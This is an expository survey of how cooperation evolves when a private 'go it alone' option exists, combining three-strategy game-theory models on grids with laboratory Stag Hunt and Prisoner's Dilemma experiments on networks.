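In a Stag Hunt, nobody earns more than a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate, so defectors can't invade the middle of a cluster. This protection disappears if defectors can profit by exploiting cooperators. Many shared problems offer both a safe alternative and a chance to free-ride. *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons* (Gross and De Dreu, 2019) gives the example of a village facing a flood. The villagers can build a dam together, which also protects anyone who doesn't help. Each villager can instead build a dam around her own house, which may cost more than her share of the big one but doesn't depend on anybody else.

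### Experiments with a private way out

Gross and De Dreu tested this choice on 160 people in groups of four. In each of 10 rounds, each person received 10 points and could put them into a shared pool or a private pool, or keep them. If the shared pool reached 160 points, or 40 per person, everyone kept their remaining points. If it fell short, only people whose private pools had reached a target kept theirs. The private target varied between 40 and 80 points.

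When solving the problem alone cost 80 points, twice a fair share of the joint solution, 80 per cent of people solved it together. When it cost 40, 99 per cent solved it alone, which wasted nothing because the two solutions cost the same. Groups wasted points at costs in between, because on average they turned to the joint solution only when solving the problem alone cost more than 1.7 times the fair share.

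Gross and De Dreu observed rather little free riding across the different costs of the private solution. When it cost 80 points, 26 per cent of people paid less than their share into the shared pool without trying to reach the private target, while 40 per cent paid more than their share. In a second experiment, people could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Punishment made joint solutions more frequent but did not reduce free riding. People who paid more than their share mostly punished those who chose the private solution, who punished them back, and groups ended up poorer.

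Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020) ran a similar game with 50 groups of four in *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*. When no private solution was available, 78 per cent of groups solved the problem together. When a private solution cost 45 units, the same as a fair share of the joint one, no group with equal resources solved the problem together, and 93 per cent of their members chose the private solution. In groups where two members had 120 units and two had 60, 26 per cent still reached the joint solution. The poorer members ran the highest risk of losing everything.

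*The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test, with 7,504 participants. Each group had two members with 120 units and two with 80. The joint solution cost 160 units in total and a private one cost 60 per person, so a group kept 240 units if everyone cooperated and 160 if everyone chose the private solution. Richer members chose the private solution almost twice as often as poorer ones, whether their wealth came from luck or from their score on a task, and inequality grew in every country.

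Greed can't explain why someone goes it alone, because that person gains nothing from other people's contributions. Gross and colleagues point out that fear can, since both free riders and people who go it alone may worry that others will exploit them. Gross and De Dreu could not separate that fear from the risk that the group would miss its target. They found that people who gave more to strangers in a separate task contributed more to the shared pool, but did not invest more or less in the private one. Every group member in these experiments affects all the others, so the experiments show how people choose among the three options but not whether clusters of neighbours help.

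### Two games in one table

Takesue (2025), in *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions*, reduced the problem to a two-player game with three strategies. Players can be cooperators, defectors (the free riders) or soloists, who solve the problem alone. The joint solution gives both players a benefit b. Two cooperators pay c each for it, and a lone cooperator pays 2c. A soloist pays c_I and gets the benefit whatever her partner does. The table uses b = 1.95, c = 1 and c_I = 1.76.

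| A player who | Partner cooperates | Partner defects or goes it alone |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | b − c = 0.95 | b − 2c = −0.05 |
| defects | b = 1.95 | 0 |
| goes it alone | b − c_I = 0.19 | b − c_I = 0.19 |

Takesue assumes c < c_I < b < 2c. Acting alone therefore costs between one and two times a fair share, the same range as in Gross and De Dreu's experiment.

Cooperators and defectors by themselves play a Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 1.95, R = 0.95, P = 0 and S = −0.05. Cooperators and soloists play a Stag Hunt, with R = 0.95, T = P = 0.19 and S = −0.05. The soloist corresponds to the hare hunter in Skyrms's game. Defectors and soloists face no dilemma, because a defector earns nothing without cooperators and a soloist always earns 0.19.

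A larger benefit b does not make free riding less tempting. The free rider receives the whole benefit too, so T − R equals c whatever b is.

### One lap in a well-mixed population

Without defectors, this is an easy Stag Hunt. Cooperation takes over a well-mixed population if the initial share of cooperators exceeds the tipping point of 2 − c_I/c, or 0.24.

Even a few defectors change the outcome. If a share x of the population cooperates, a defector earns (2c − b) + (b − c)x more than a cooperator, which here is 0.05 + 0.95x. This is always positive, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors keeps falling until hardly any cooperators are left. Soloists then replace the defectors, who have almost nobody left to exploit.

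Once everyone is a soloist, the population stops changing, because a lone cooperator would earn −0.05 and a lone defector 0, while the soloists earn 0.19. Defectors take over a population of cooperators, and soloists take over a population of defectors, so the all-soloist state is the only stable one.

The result depends on how harsh the dilemma is. In an earlier version, described in *Evolution of cooperation in a three-strategy game combining snowdrift and stag hunt*, Takesue (2024) assumed that b exceeds 2c, so a player does better by providing the benefit alone if nobody else will. Cooperators and defectors together can then resist soloists if (b − c)(c_I − c) > c². With b = 3.6, c = 1 and c_I = 1.6, the left side is 1.56, and the population can settle at 62 per cent cooperators and 38 per cent defectors. Universal self-reliance is also stable.

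### The chase on a grid

Cooperators can return as a cluster on a grid, but not in a well-mixed population, where the first few meet only soloists. Takesue's 2025 simulations used a four-neighbour grid, usually 120 by 120 players, with strategies placed at random. Players copied a random neighbour under the Fermi rule, with selection strength β = 10, and switched to a random strategy with probability 1 in 10,000.

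With b = 1.9 and c = 1, soloists took over when the payoff penalty for acting alone was small. When the penalty was larger, all three strategies survived, but the share of cooperators never rose above 0.23 and was highest at intermediate penalties.

The table gives each player's total payoff from four neighbours, again with b = 1.95 and c_I = 1.76.

| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperator | Defector | Soloist |
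|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.95 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 3.90 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 2.80 | 5.85 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 3.80 | 7.80 | 0.76 |

A block of cooperators has soloists on its right and defectors on its left. A cooperator on the straight right edge has three cooperating neighbours and earns 2.80, while the soloist opposite earns 0.76. The soloist copies the cooperator, so the block grows to the right.

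On the left, the cooperators also seem to be winning at first, since a defector on a straight front touches one cooperator and earns 1.95, while that cooperator earns 2.80. If the defector copies her, he has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 0.80. The defectors above and below him now each touch two cooperators and earn 3.90, more than any cooperator on the grid can earn. They convert him back, along with the cooperators behind the old front, so defection spreads into the block.

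Further left, the defectors have no cooperators left to exploit. A defector with no cooperating neighbours earns 0 and almost always copies a soloist it compares itself with. Soloists therefore replace defectors, defectors replace cooperators, and cooperators replace soloists. Biologists and physicists call this pattern cyclic dominance, which also occurs in rock-paper-scissors. Takesue started one simulation from a prepared arrangement and saw the boundaries between strategies sweep across the grid, with rotating spirals where all three met.

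An earlier paper, Szabó and Hauert's *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, found the same cycle with loners, who decline to play and receive a small fixed payoff. The cycle also depends on the network. Shen, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*, studied the same three choices in Nowak and May's version of the dilemma, where S = 0. On a grid, the three strategies rise and fall at different times in different places, so their overall shares change little. On random networks where every player has the same number of neighbours, the whole population swings together. Some of these swings eliminated the players who opted out, and defectors then took over.

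### Full cooperation, and how one mutant ends it

Takesue also used a payoff table in which R = 1 and P = 0, T and S can vary freely, and a soloist earns a fixed σ between 0 and 1. Without mutation, some of these games ended in full cooperation. With T = 1.6 and S = −0.16, some runs first ended in full cooperation at σ = 0.18, while soloists took over in the others. At σ = 0.38, every run ended in full cooperation.

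The soloists make this possible by eliminating the defectors. The surviving clusters of cooperators then face only soloists, and the game becomes a plain Stag Hunt. σ has to be high enough for soloists to beat defectors before the cooperators die out, but low enough for cooperators to beat soloists afterwards. A cooperator at the corner of a block earns 2 + 2S and the soloists beside it earn 4σ, so clusters can expand at their corners only if σ is below (1 + S)/2. This threshold is 0.42 when S = −0.16 and 0.5 when S = 0. It fits the simulations fairly well, since soloists won in Takesue's runs with mutation once σ reached about 0.5, and in Shen and colleagues' model above about 0.52.

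A worse payoff for exploited cooperators can help cooperation. With T = 1.6 and S = 0, full cooperation appeared only when σ reached 0.46, but with S = −0.16 it appeared over a much wider range. This is probably because cooperators next to defectors die out faster, leaving the defectors no one to exploit. In Shen and colleagues' model, a very high T had a similar effect, and full cooperation was most common when T was 1.9 or more.

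Rare mutations often made the share of cooperators fall from one to zero, at a mutation rate of one in 10,000 and even at one in 100 million. On a grid of 120 by 120 players, the lower rate still produces about 29 mutations in the 200,000 rounds that Takesue typically ran before measuring.

At T = 1.6, S = −0.16 and σ = 0.38, one mutant defector can end cooperation in a fully cooperative population. A mutant soloist earns 1.52 while her neighbours earn 2.84, so she soon copies them. A mutant defector earns 6.40. Her neighbours still earn 2.84, and no cooperator earns more than 4, so they copy her. Defection spreads until no cooperators remain. The defectors then earn 0 from each other, so they copy the next mutant soloist, who earns 1.52, and soloists take over.

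A single mutation can therefore move a population out of universal cooperation or universal defection, but moving it out of universal self-reliance takes a patch of about four cooperators, because a cooperator among soloists needs two cooperating neighbours to earn more than a soloist. When mutations are rare, the population stays self-reliant.

### Which protection the reward still gives

The reward R still protects cooperators from soloists, who choose safety, because it is larger than the soloist's payoff. A lone soloist therefore can't spread inside a cluster, and a cluster can expand among soloists if solving the problem privately leaves them with a low enough payoff.

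R is higher than the soloist's payoff, but this doesn't protect cooperators from free riders, because T is still higher than R. In the two-strategy Stag Hunt, R > T was enough to protect cooperators, because the hare hunter was the only kind of defector. Here, only the shape of the cluster's edge and the soloists behind the free riders hold the free riders back.

Cooperators have even less protection when players choose best replies. In Takesue's 2025 game, defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating whatever the neighbours do, so these players abandon cooperation and then go it alone. *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (Takesue, 2026) is therefore more informative about the milder game, where b exceeds 2c. With four neighbours and moderate benefits, cooperation survived if b exceeded 7c/3 and going it alone cost more than 7c/4, because a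 player with one cooperating neighbour then does best by cooperating too. With eight neighbours, the thresholds are 15c/7 and 15c/8. With fewer neighbours, cooperation can survive when going it alone costs less, but it needs a larger benefit.

Repeated play can restore the missing protection because it raises R above T. With R = 1, universal cooperation in Shen and colleagues' well-mixed model becomes stable if cooperators play tit-for-tat and games last more than T rounds on average. Any positive payoff for opting out also makes universal defection unstable. Repeated play also helps cooperators on Takesue's grid. If neighbours play three rounds on average and cooperators stop cooperating with anyone who has defected, a lone defector still earns 6.40, because he exploits each neighbour only once. Each neighbour now earns 8.84, so the defector goes back to cooperating.

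## Experiments with people on rings, grids and networks

Every model described so far gives its players a rule for changing strategy, and the rule often determines which strategy wins. In an experiment, people decide for themselves how to change strategy. Each participant sits at a computer and plays the same few anonymous neighbours in every round, choosing one action against all of them and earning money according to the payoffs. The instructions usually give the actions neutral names, such as colours or shapes.

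### Circles and a lattice

Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998), in *Coordination and local interaction*, compared groups of three, in which everyone played everyone else, with circles of eight, in which each person played their two neighbors. The payoffs were R = 90, T = 60, P = 80 and S = 10, which puts the tipping point at 0.7. Because T is below P, hare hunters earn more beside other hare hunters than beside stag hunters.

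Each player earned the lower of her two payoffs instead of their sum. One hare-hunting neighbour therefore cut a stag hunter's earnings from 90 to 10. If neighbours are drawn at random, hunting stag pays better under this rule only when at least about 80 per cent of the population hunts stag.

Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000), in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, compared these two games with four others in which players earned the average of their payoffs. Eight populations played each game for 20 rounds. The lattice was a four-by-four grid with joined edges and four neighbours per player.

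| Arrangement | Earnings | Stag hunters in round 1 | Stag hunters over all rounds | Populations that reached all stag | Populations that reached all hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| groups of 3 | lower payoff | 71% | 85% | 7 | 2 |
| circle of 8, two neighbours | lower payoff | 53% | 25% | 1 | 8 |
| groups of 3 | average | 75% | 88% | 8 | 1 |
| circle of 8, two neighbours | average | 69% | 72% | 5 | 2 |
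| circle of 16, four neighbours | average | 53% | 66% | 4 | 1 |
| lattice of 16, four neighbours | average | 49% | 39% | 1 | 5 |

The second row seems to match Ellison's prediction that hare hunting takes over a ring. But when players earned the average, five of the eight circles reached universal stag hunting and four stayed there, even though hare was still the best reply to a single hare-hunting neighbour. Under that payoff rule, the difference between groups and circles was not statistically significant.

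The last two rows contradict the best-reply models. On the circle of 16, the stag hunter at the end of a run has two stag-hunting neighbours but needs three for stag to be her best reply, so she should switch to hare. On the lattice, a stag hunter on a straight front has three and should stay. Yet people hunted stag much less on the lattice, although they had read the same instructions and didn't know which arrangement they were in. Copying the best-earning neighbour wouldn't have made the lattice's straight fronts retreat either, because a stag hunter at the front earns 280 in total, the hare hunter opposite earns 300 and the stag hunter behind earns 360, so nobody would switch.

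Berninghaus and colleagues attribute the difference to instability. People changed their choices more often on the lattice, and the more changes a person had seen among her neighbours, the more likely she was to play safe. In the researchers' simulations, players who followed the same rule in both arrangements also changed their choices more often on the lattice.

### Experiments in which most people hunted stag

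Cassar (2007), *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, had 18 people play a Stag Hunt for about 80 rounds on networks where each person had four neighbours on average. The networks were rings, random networks or small worlds, which combine many triangles with a few shortcuts. The survey *Networks in the laboratory* (Choi, Gallo and Kariv, 2015) gives the payoffs as R = 5, T = 4, P = 1 and S = −1, so the tipping point is two thirds, as in the running Stag Hunt. Players chose stag about 70 per cent of the time, and most often in small worlds.

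Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, doubt that Cassar's differences between networks are statistically reliable. They ran four sessions of 20 people, with R = 5, T = 4, P = 3 and S = 1, which again put the tipping point at two thirds. Everyone had five neighbours, who in the random network were seldom linked to one another. In the cliquish network, each person was linked to the other four members of a group of five and to one person outside it. In each session, people played 30 rounds on each of two random and two cliquish networks.

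About 85 per cent of people hunted stag in the first round, and nearly everyone soon did on both the random and the cliquish networks. But when simulated best repliers started from the same 85 per cent, about 31 per cent fewer of them hunted stag on the random network than on the cliquish one. The one effect of the cliques on people was that two of the eight cliquish networks ended with some cliques hunting stag and others hare. A clique can keep to either action because four of each member's five neighbours are inside it.

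Frey and colleagues (2012) tested ten networks of six people with R = 900, T = 660, P = 780 and S = 120. Almost every group ended up hunting stag, and the shape of the network made no significant difference. *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games* suggests that one reason is how quickly experienced players settled on stag, which left little room for the network to matter.

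The tipping points don't support Choi and colleagues' suggestion that the studies may disagree because stag hunting was riskier in some of them than in others. Frey's groups cooperated even though their tipping point was 0.73, slightly higher than the 0.7 in the games on circles and the lattice. The reward for coordinating on stag doesn't explain the disagreement either. It was only 15 per cent above the hare payoff in Frey's game and 12.5 per cent above it in Berninghaus's, compared with 67 per cent in Antonioni's.

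Information is a more likely cause. In most of Frey's runs, people could see the choices and positions of all the others, whereas on the circles and the lattice they learned only how many of their own neighbours had chosen each action. People who can see everyone's choices can tell when nearly the whole group is hunting stag. Antonioni's players also saw only their own neighbours, however, so for them the high share of stag hunters at the start probably mattered more. That share was 85 per cent, far above the tipping point, while the lattice populations started at 49 per cent, well below it.

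First-round choices also had a large influence on where the population ended in an experiment by My and colleagues, which Antonioni and colleagues review. The experiment used three Stag Hunts, played on circles of eight and in mixing populations. Most people began with stag. Circles moved to hare more often than mixing populations did, especially when the tipping point was high, but many circles stayed with stag.

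### How people responded to neighbours who hunted hare

Berninghaus and colleagues counted how often people chose each action, given their own last choice and their neighbours' last choices. These are the shares who chose stag on the lattice:

| Neighbours who hunted stag | Players who had hunted stag | Players who had hunted hare |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.5% | 65.8% |
| 3 | 90.4% | 54.4% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 19.2% |
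| 1 | 52.4% | 8.4% |
| 0 | 37.2% | 0.4% |

Someone who always chose the best reply would hunt stag in the first two rows and hare in the other three, whatever she had done before. People tended towards the best reply, but they also tended to repeat their previous choice. With two stag-hunting neighbours, those who had just hunted stag were three times as likely to hunt it again as those who had just hunted hare were to switch to stag. Berninghaus and colleagues suggest that this could be inertia, or that some people were more inclined to one action throughout.

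This persistence explains why hare hunting didn't spread round the circles as it does in Ellison's model. On the circle of eight with average payoffs, a stag hunter with one hare-hunting neighbour switched to hare 20 per cent of the time, and a hare hunter with one stag-hunting neighbour switched to stag 18 per cent of the time. The boundary between stag and hare hunters therefore hardly moved in 20 rounds. When players earned the lower payoff, the rates were 35 and 13 per cent, and hare hunting spread.

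Antonioni and colleagues also reject pure best reply. The chance of hunting stag rose gradually with the share of neighbours who had done so, with no sharp jump at two thirds. With neighbours' choices held equal, a person who had just hunted stag was at least 50 percentage points more likely to choose it than one who hadn't. When the researchers simulated players with this estimated behaviour, the difference between the two networks disappeared, as it had in the laboratory.

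Neither experiment showed people what their neighbours had earned, so nobody could copy a high earner, which is the main way clusters of stag hunters grow in the simulations. Among these studies, the only hint of imitation in a Stag Hunt comes from My's circles, where a kind of imitation fitted people's choices better than best reply did. Best reply fitted the choices in the mixing populations.

### Prisoner's Dilemmas with payoffs that favour clusters

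Cassar also had people play a Prisoner's Dilemma on the same three kinds of network. Its payoffs were R = 4, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, so compared with her Stag Hunt the values of R and T are swapped and exploited cooperators lose a little less. Cooperation fell to between 20 and 30 per cent by the last rounds, against about 70 per cent for stag. This is the nearest laboratory equivalent of the running pair, and the gap is large. (Cassar reports that cooperation was lower in small worlds than in the other two networks. The survey by Choi and colleagues has it the other way round.)

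Most of the later experiments were on grids, and three of them used payoffs that should let a cooperative cluster grow if people copy their best-paid neighbour. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) reproduced Nowak and May's set-up with 169 people on a 13 by 13 grid with joined edges and eight neighbours each. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, exploiting a cooperator paid 10, and anyone facing a defector got nothing. A cooperator on a straight front would earn 35 cents and the defector opposite 30, so defectors who copied would switch to cooperation. In their simulations of copiers on a grid of this size, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100 per cent.

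With fixed neighbours, more than half of the people cooperated in the first round. That share fell for about 25 rounds and levelled off near 20 per cent. The same people then played 60 rounds with neighbours who changed every round, and cooperation stayed near 20 per cent throughout. In a third part, they had fixed neighbours again for 58 rounds. Cooperation started at 32 per cent and soon fell back to about 20 per cent. Fixed neighbours encouraged people to try cooperating, but only at the start.

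Because the same people played all three parts in a fixed order, the effects of experience and network are hard to separate. A study by Arne Traulsen and colleagues from the same year avoids this problem by using different people for each condition. In it, 400 people played 25 rounds on four-by-four grids with four neighbours each, 15 groups with fixed neighbours and 10 with reshuffled ones. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and found no significant difference in cooperation or earnings between the two conditions. The median person earned 15.40 euros with fixed neighbours and 15.00 euros with changing ones.

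Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012) used the payoffs of the 13 by 13 experiment with many more people. More than 600 played on a grid, and more than 600 others played on a network in which a few people had many more neighbours than the rest. Cooperation reached the same low level on both, although in simulations networks like this one often produce far more cooperation than grids.

The most recent of these experiments, *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020), put 144 people on four-by-four grids for 50 rounds, with R = 5, T = 6, P = 1 and S = 0. These payoffs favour clusters even more. On a straight front the cooperator earns 15 and the defector 9, and even a corner cooperator, with 10, earns more than the defector beside her. Cooperation still fell from 50 per cent and settled between 30 and 40 per cent.

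### Copying and moody cooperation

About three quarters of the choices in Traulsen's experiment matched the action of the player's best-paid neighbour. This is weak evidence of copying, because that neighbour was almost always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be copying. To find out how many matches would arise by chance, the researchers shuffled people's positions on the grid, kept their sequences of choices and counted again. The real number of matches was no higher than chance in the 13 by 13 experiment, but higher by a small, statistically significant amount in the 400-person data. None of the 169 people said in the questionnaire that they had copied their best-paid neighbour.

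Grujić and colleagues found a different pattern, which they called moody conditional cooperation. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected were no more likely, and sometimes less likely, to cooperate when surrounded by cooperators. In the third part of the experiment, 91 of the 169 people behaved this way, 69 always or mostly defected, and 9 always or mostly cooperated. In Traulsen's data and the 2020 experiment, people's choices depended on their own last move in much the same way.

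A cluster cannot grow among such people. Cooperators at its edge have fewer cooperating neighbours than those inside, so they switch to defection more often, while defectors next to the cluster start cooperating only about as often as defectors surrounded by other defectors. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, the lattice table above shows that a hare hunter's chance of switching rises from almost nothing with no stag-hunting neighbours to two thirds with four. Defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma have no such reason to switch, because a defector surrounded by cooperators already earns the highest payoff in the game.

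The two Grujić papers differ on why people cooperate conditionally. In the 13 by 13 experiment, conditional cooperation was much weaker when neighbours changed every round, and the 2010 paper treats it as a form of direct reciprocity. In the 400-person data, it was equally strong with fixed and changing neighbours. People in the second data set had played only one version of the game, so some may have responded to their previous neighbours' choices out of habit, whereas the 169 people in the 13 by 13 experiment had already learned that this was useless.

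There is some evidence that people copy others when they can see what others earn. Grujić and Lenaerts showed earnings to 80 people and hid them from 64. Cooperation and earnings were similar overall, but when a neighbour had earned much more, people who could see this were more likely to switch to the other action or, if they were already defecting, to keep defecting. The effect grew with the difference in earnings, as it does under the Fermi rule and proportional imitation. An earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel found no such effect, but it compared people who saw exact earnings with people who saw averages, so everyone had some information to copy from.

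The 2020 study's statistics are less secure than they look because Grujić and Lenaerts treat 7,200 choices as independent, although the 16 people in a session respond to each other for 50 rounds. They also concede that a person who sees a neighbour earn more may defect out of annoyance rather than to imitate.

The 2012 paper tested whether copying of this strength can sustain clusters by fitting three rules to the 400-person data: copying the best neighbour with some random choices, the Fermi rule with random choices, and moody conditional cooperation. In simulations with the fitted values, none of the three made a grid more cooperative than a population with changing neighbours, even on much larger grids. People often switched when all four neighbours had made the same choice as them, and this much random switching breaks up clusters before they can grow. Copying the best neighbour without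 random choices helps clusters most in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but people follow that rule least.

Roca and colleagues' simulations with proportional imitation match the experiments better, since they predict little benefit from a grid in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But they also predict that cooperation dies out in most of these games, whereas a fifth or more of people's choices were still cooperative after dozens of rounds.

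### When a fixed network might help

Rand and colleagues (2014) did find that a fixed network can sustain cooperation, and they proposed a condition for it. The number of neighbours has to be smaller than

(R + T − P − S) / (T + P − R − S),

which for the running Prisoner's Dilemma is 2. The condition is the one for death–birth updating under weak selection, σ(R − P) > T − S, solved for the number of neighbours. It can be checked against the four Prisoner's Dilemma experiments with known payoffs:

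| Experiment | R, T, P, S | Ratio | Neighbours | Later cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 7, 10, 0, 0 | 5.7 | 8 | about 20% |
| Cassar | 4, 5, 1, 0 | 4 | 4 on average | 20–30% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 7, 10, 0, 0 | 5.7 | 4 | 20–30% |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 5, 6, 1, 0 | 5 | 4 | 30–40% |

The first two experiments fail the condition, so their low cooperation doesn't count against it. The last two meet it. Grujić and Lenaerts chose their payoffs to meet it and expected 45 to 60 per cent cooperation. They also expected cooperators and defectors to earn about the same, but defectors earned significantly more. They suggest that the ratio may have to exceed the number of neighbours by a wider margin. Choi and colleagues list other possible causes of the disagreement, including the regular networks Rand's group used and details of how they set up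 the game.

People in these experiments must each choose a single action against all their neighbours, so they can't punish a defector without also punishing the neighbours who cooperate. This makes cooperation harder than in the repeated games where a Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt.

In a related game, Suri and Watts (2011) also found that the shape of the network had no significant effect on average contributions. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, groups of 24 people contributed to a common good that benefited only their neighbours, on five networks ranging from separate cliques to a random network. Cliques can even hinder people who only need to agree. Judd and colleagues gave groups of 36 three minutes to settle on one of nine colours, and groups on more cliquish networks succeeded less often.

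Networks help cooperation much more when people can change their links. Choi and colleagues describe a 2011 Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Rand and colleagues with R = 50, T = 100, P = 0 and S = −50. When players could revise 30 per cent of the links in each round, cooperation stayed at about 60 per cent, well above its level with fixed links, random partners or only 10 per cent of links open to revision. Defectors had a reason to start cooperating, because cooperators would then link to them.

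Riedl and colleagues found a similar effect in a minimum-effort game. Groups of 8 and of 24 moved to the safe, inefficient equilibrium when everyone had to play everyone. When people could choose their partners, they refused to play those who made little effort, and most groups reached the efficient equilibrium. By then nearly everyone was linked to everyone again, so the network was almost the same as in the groups without a choice of partners.
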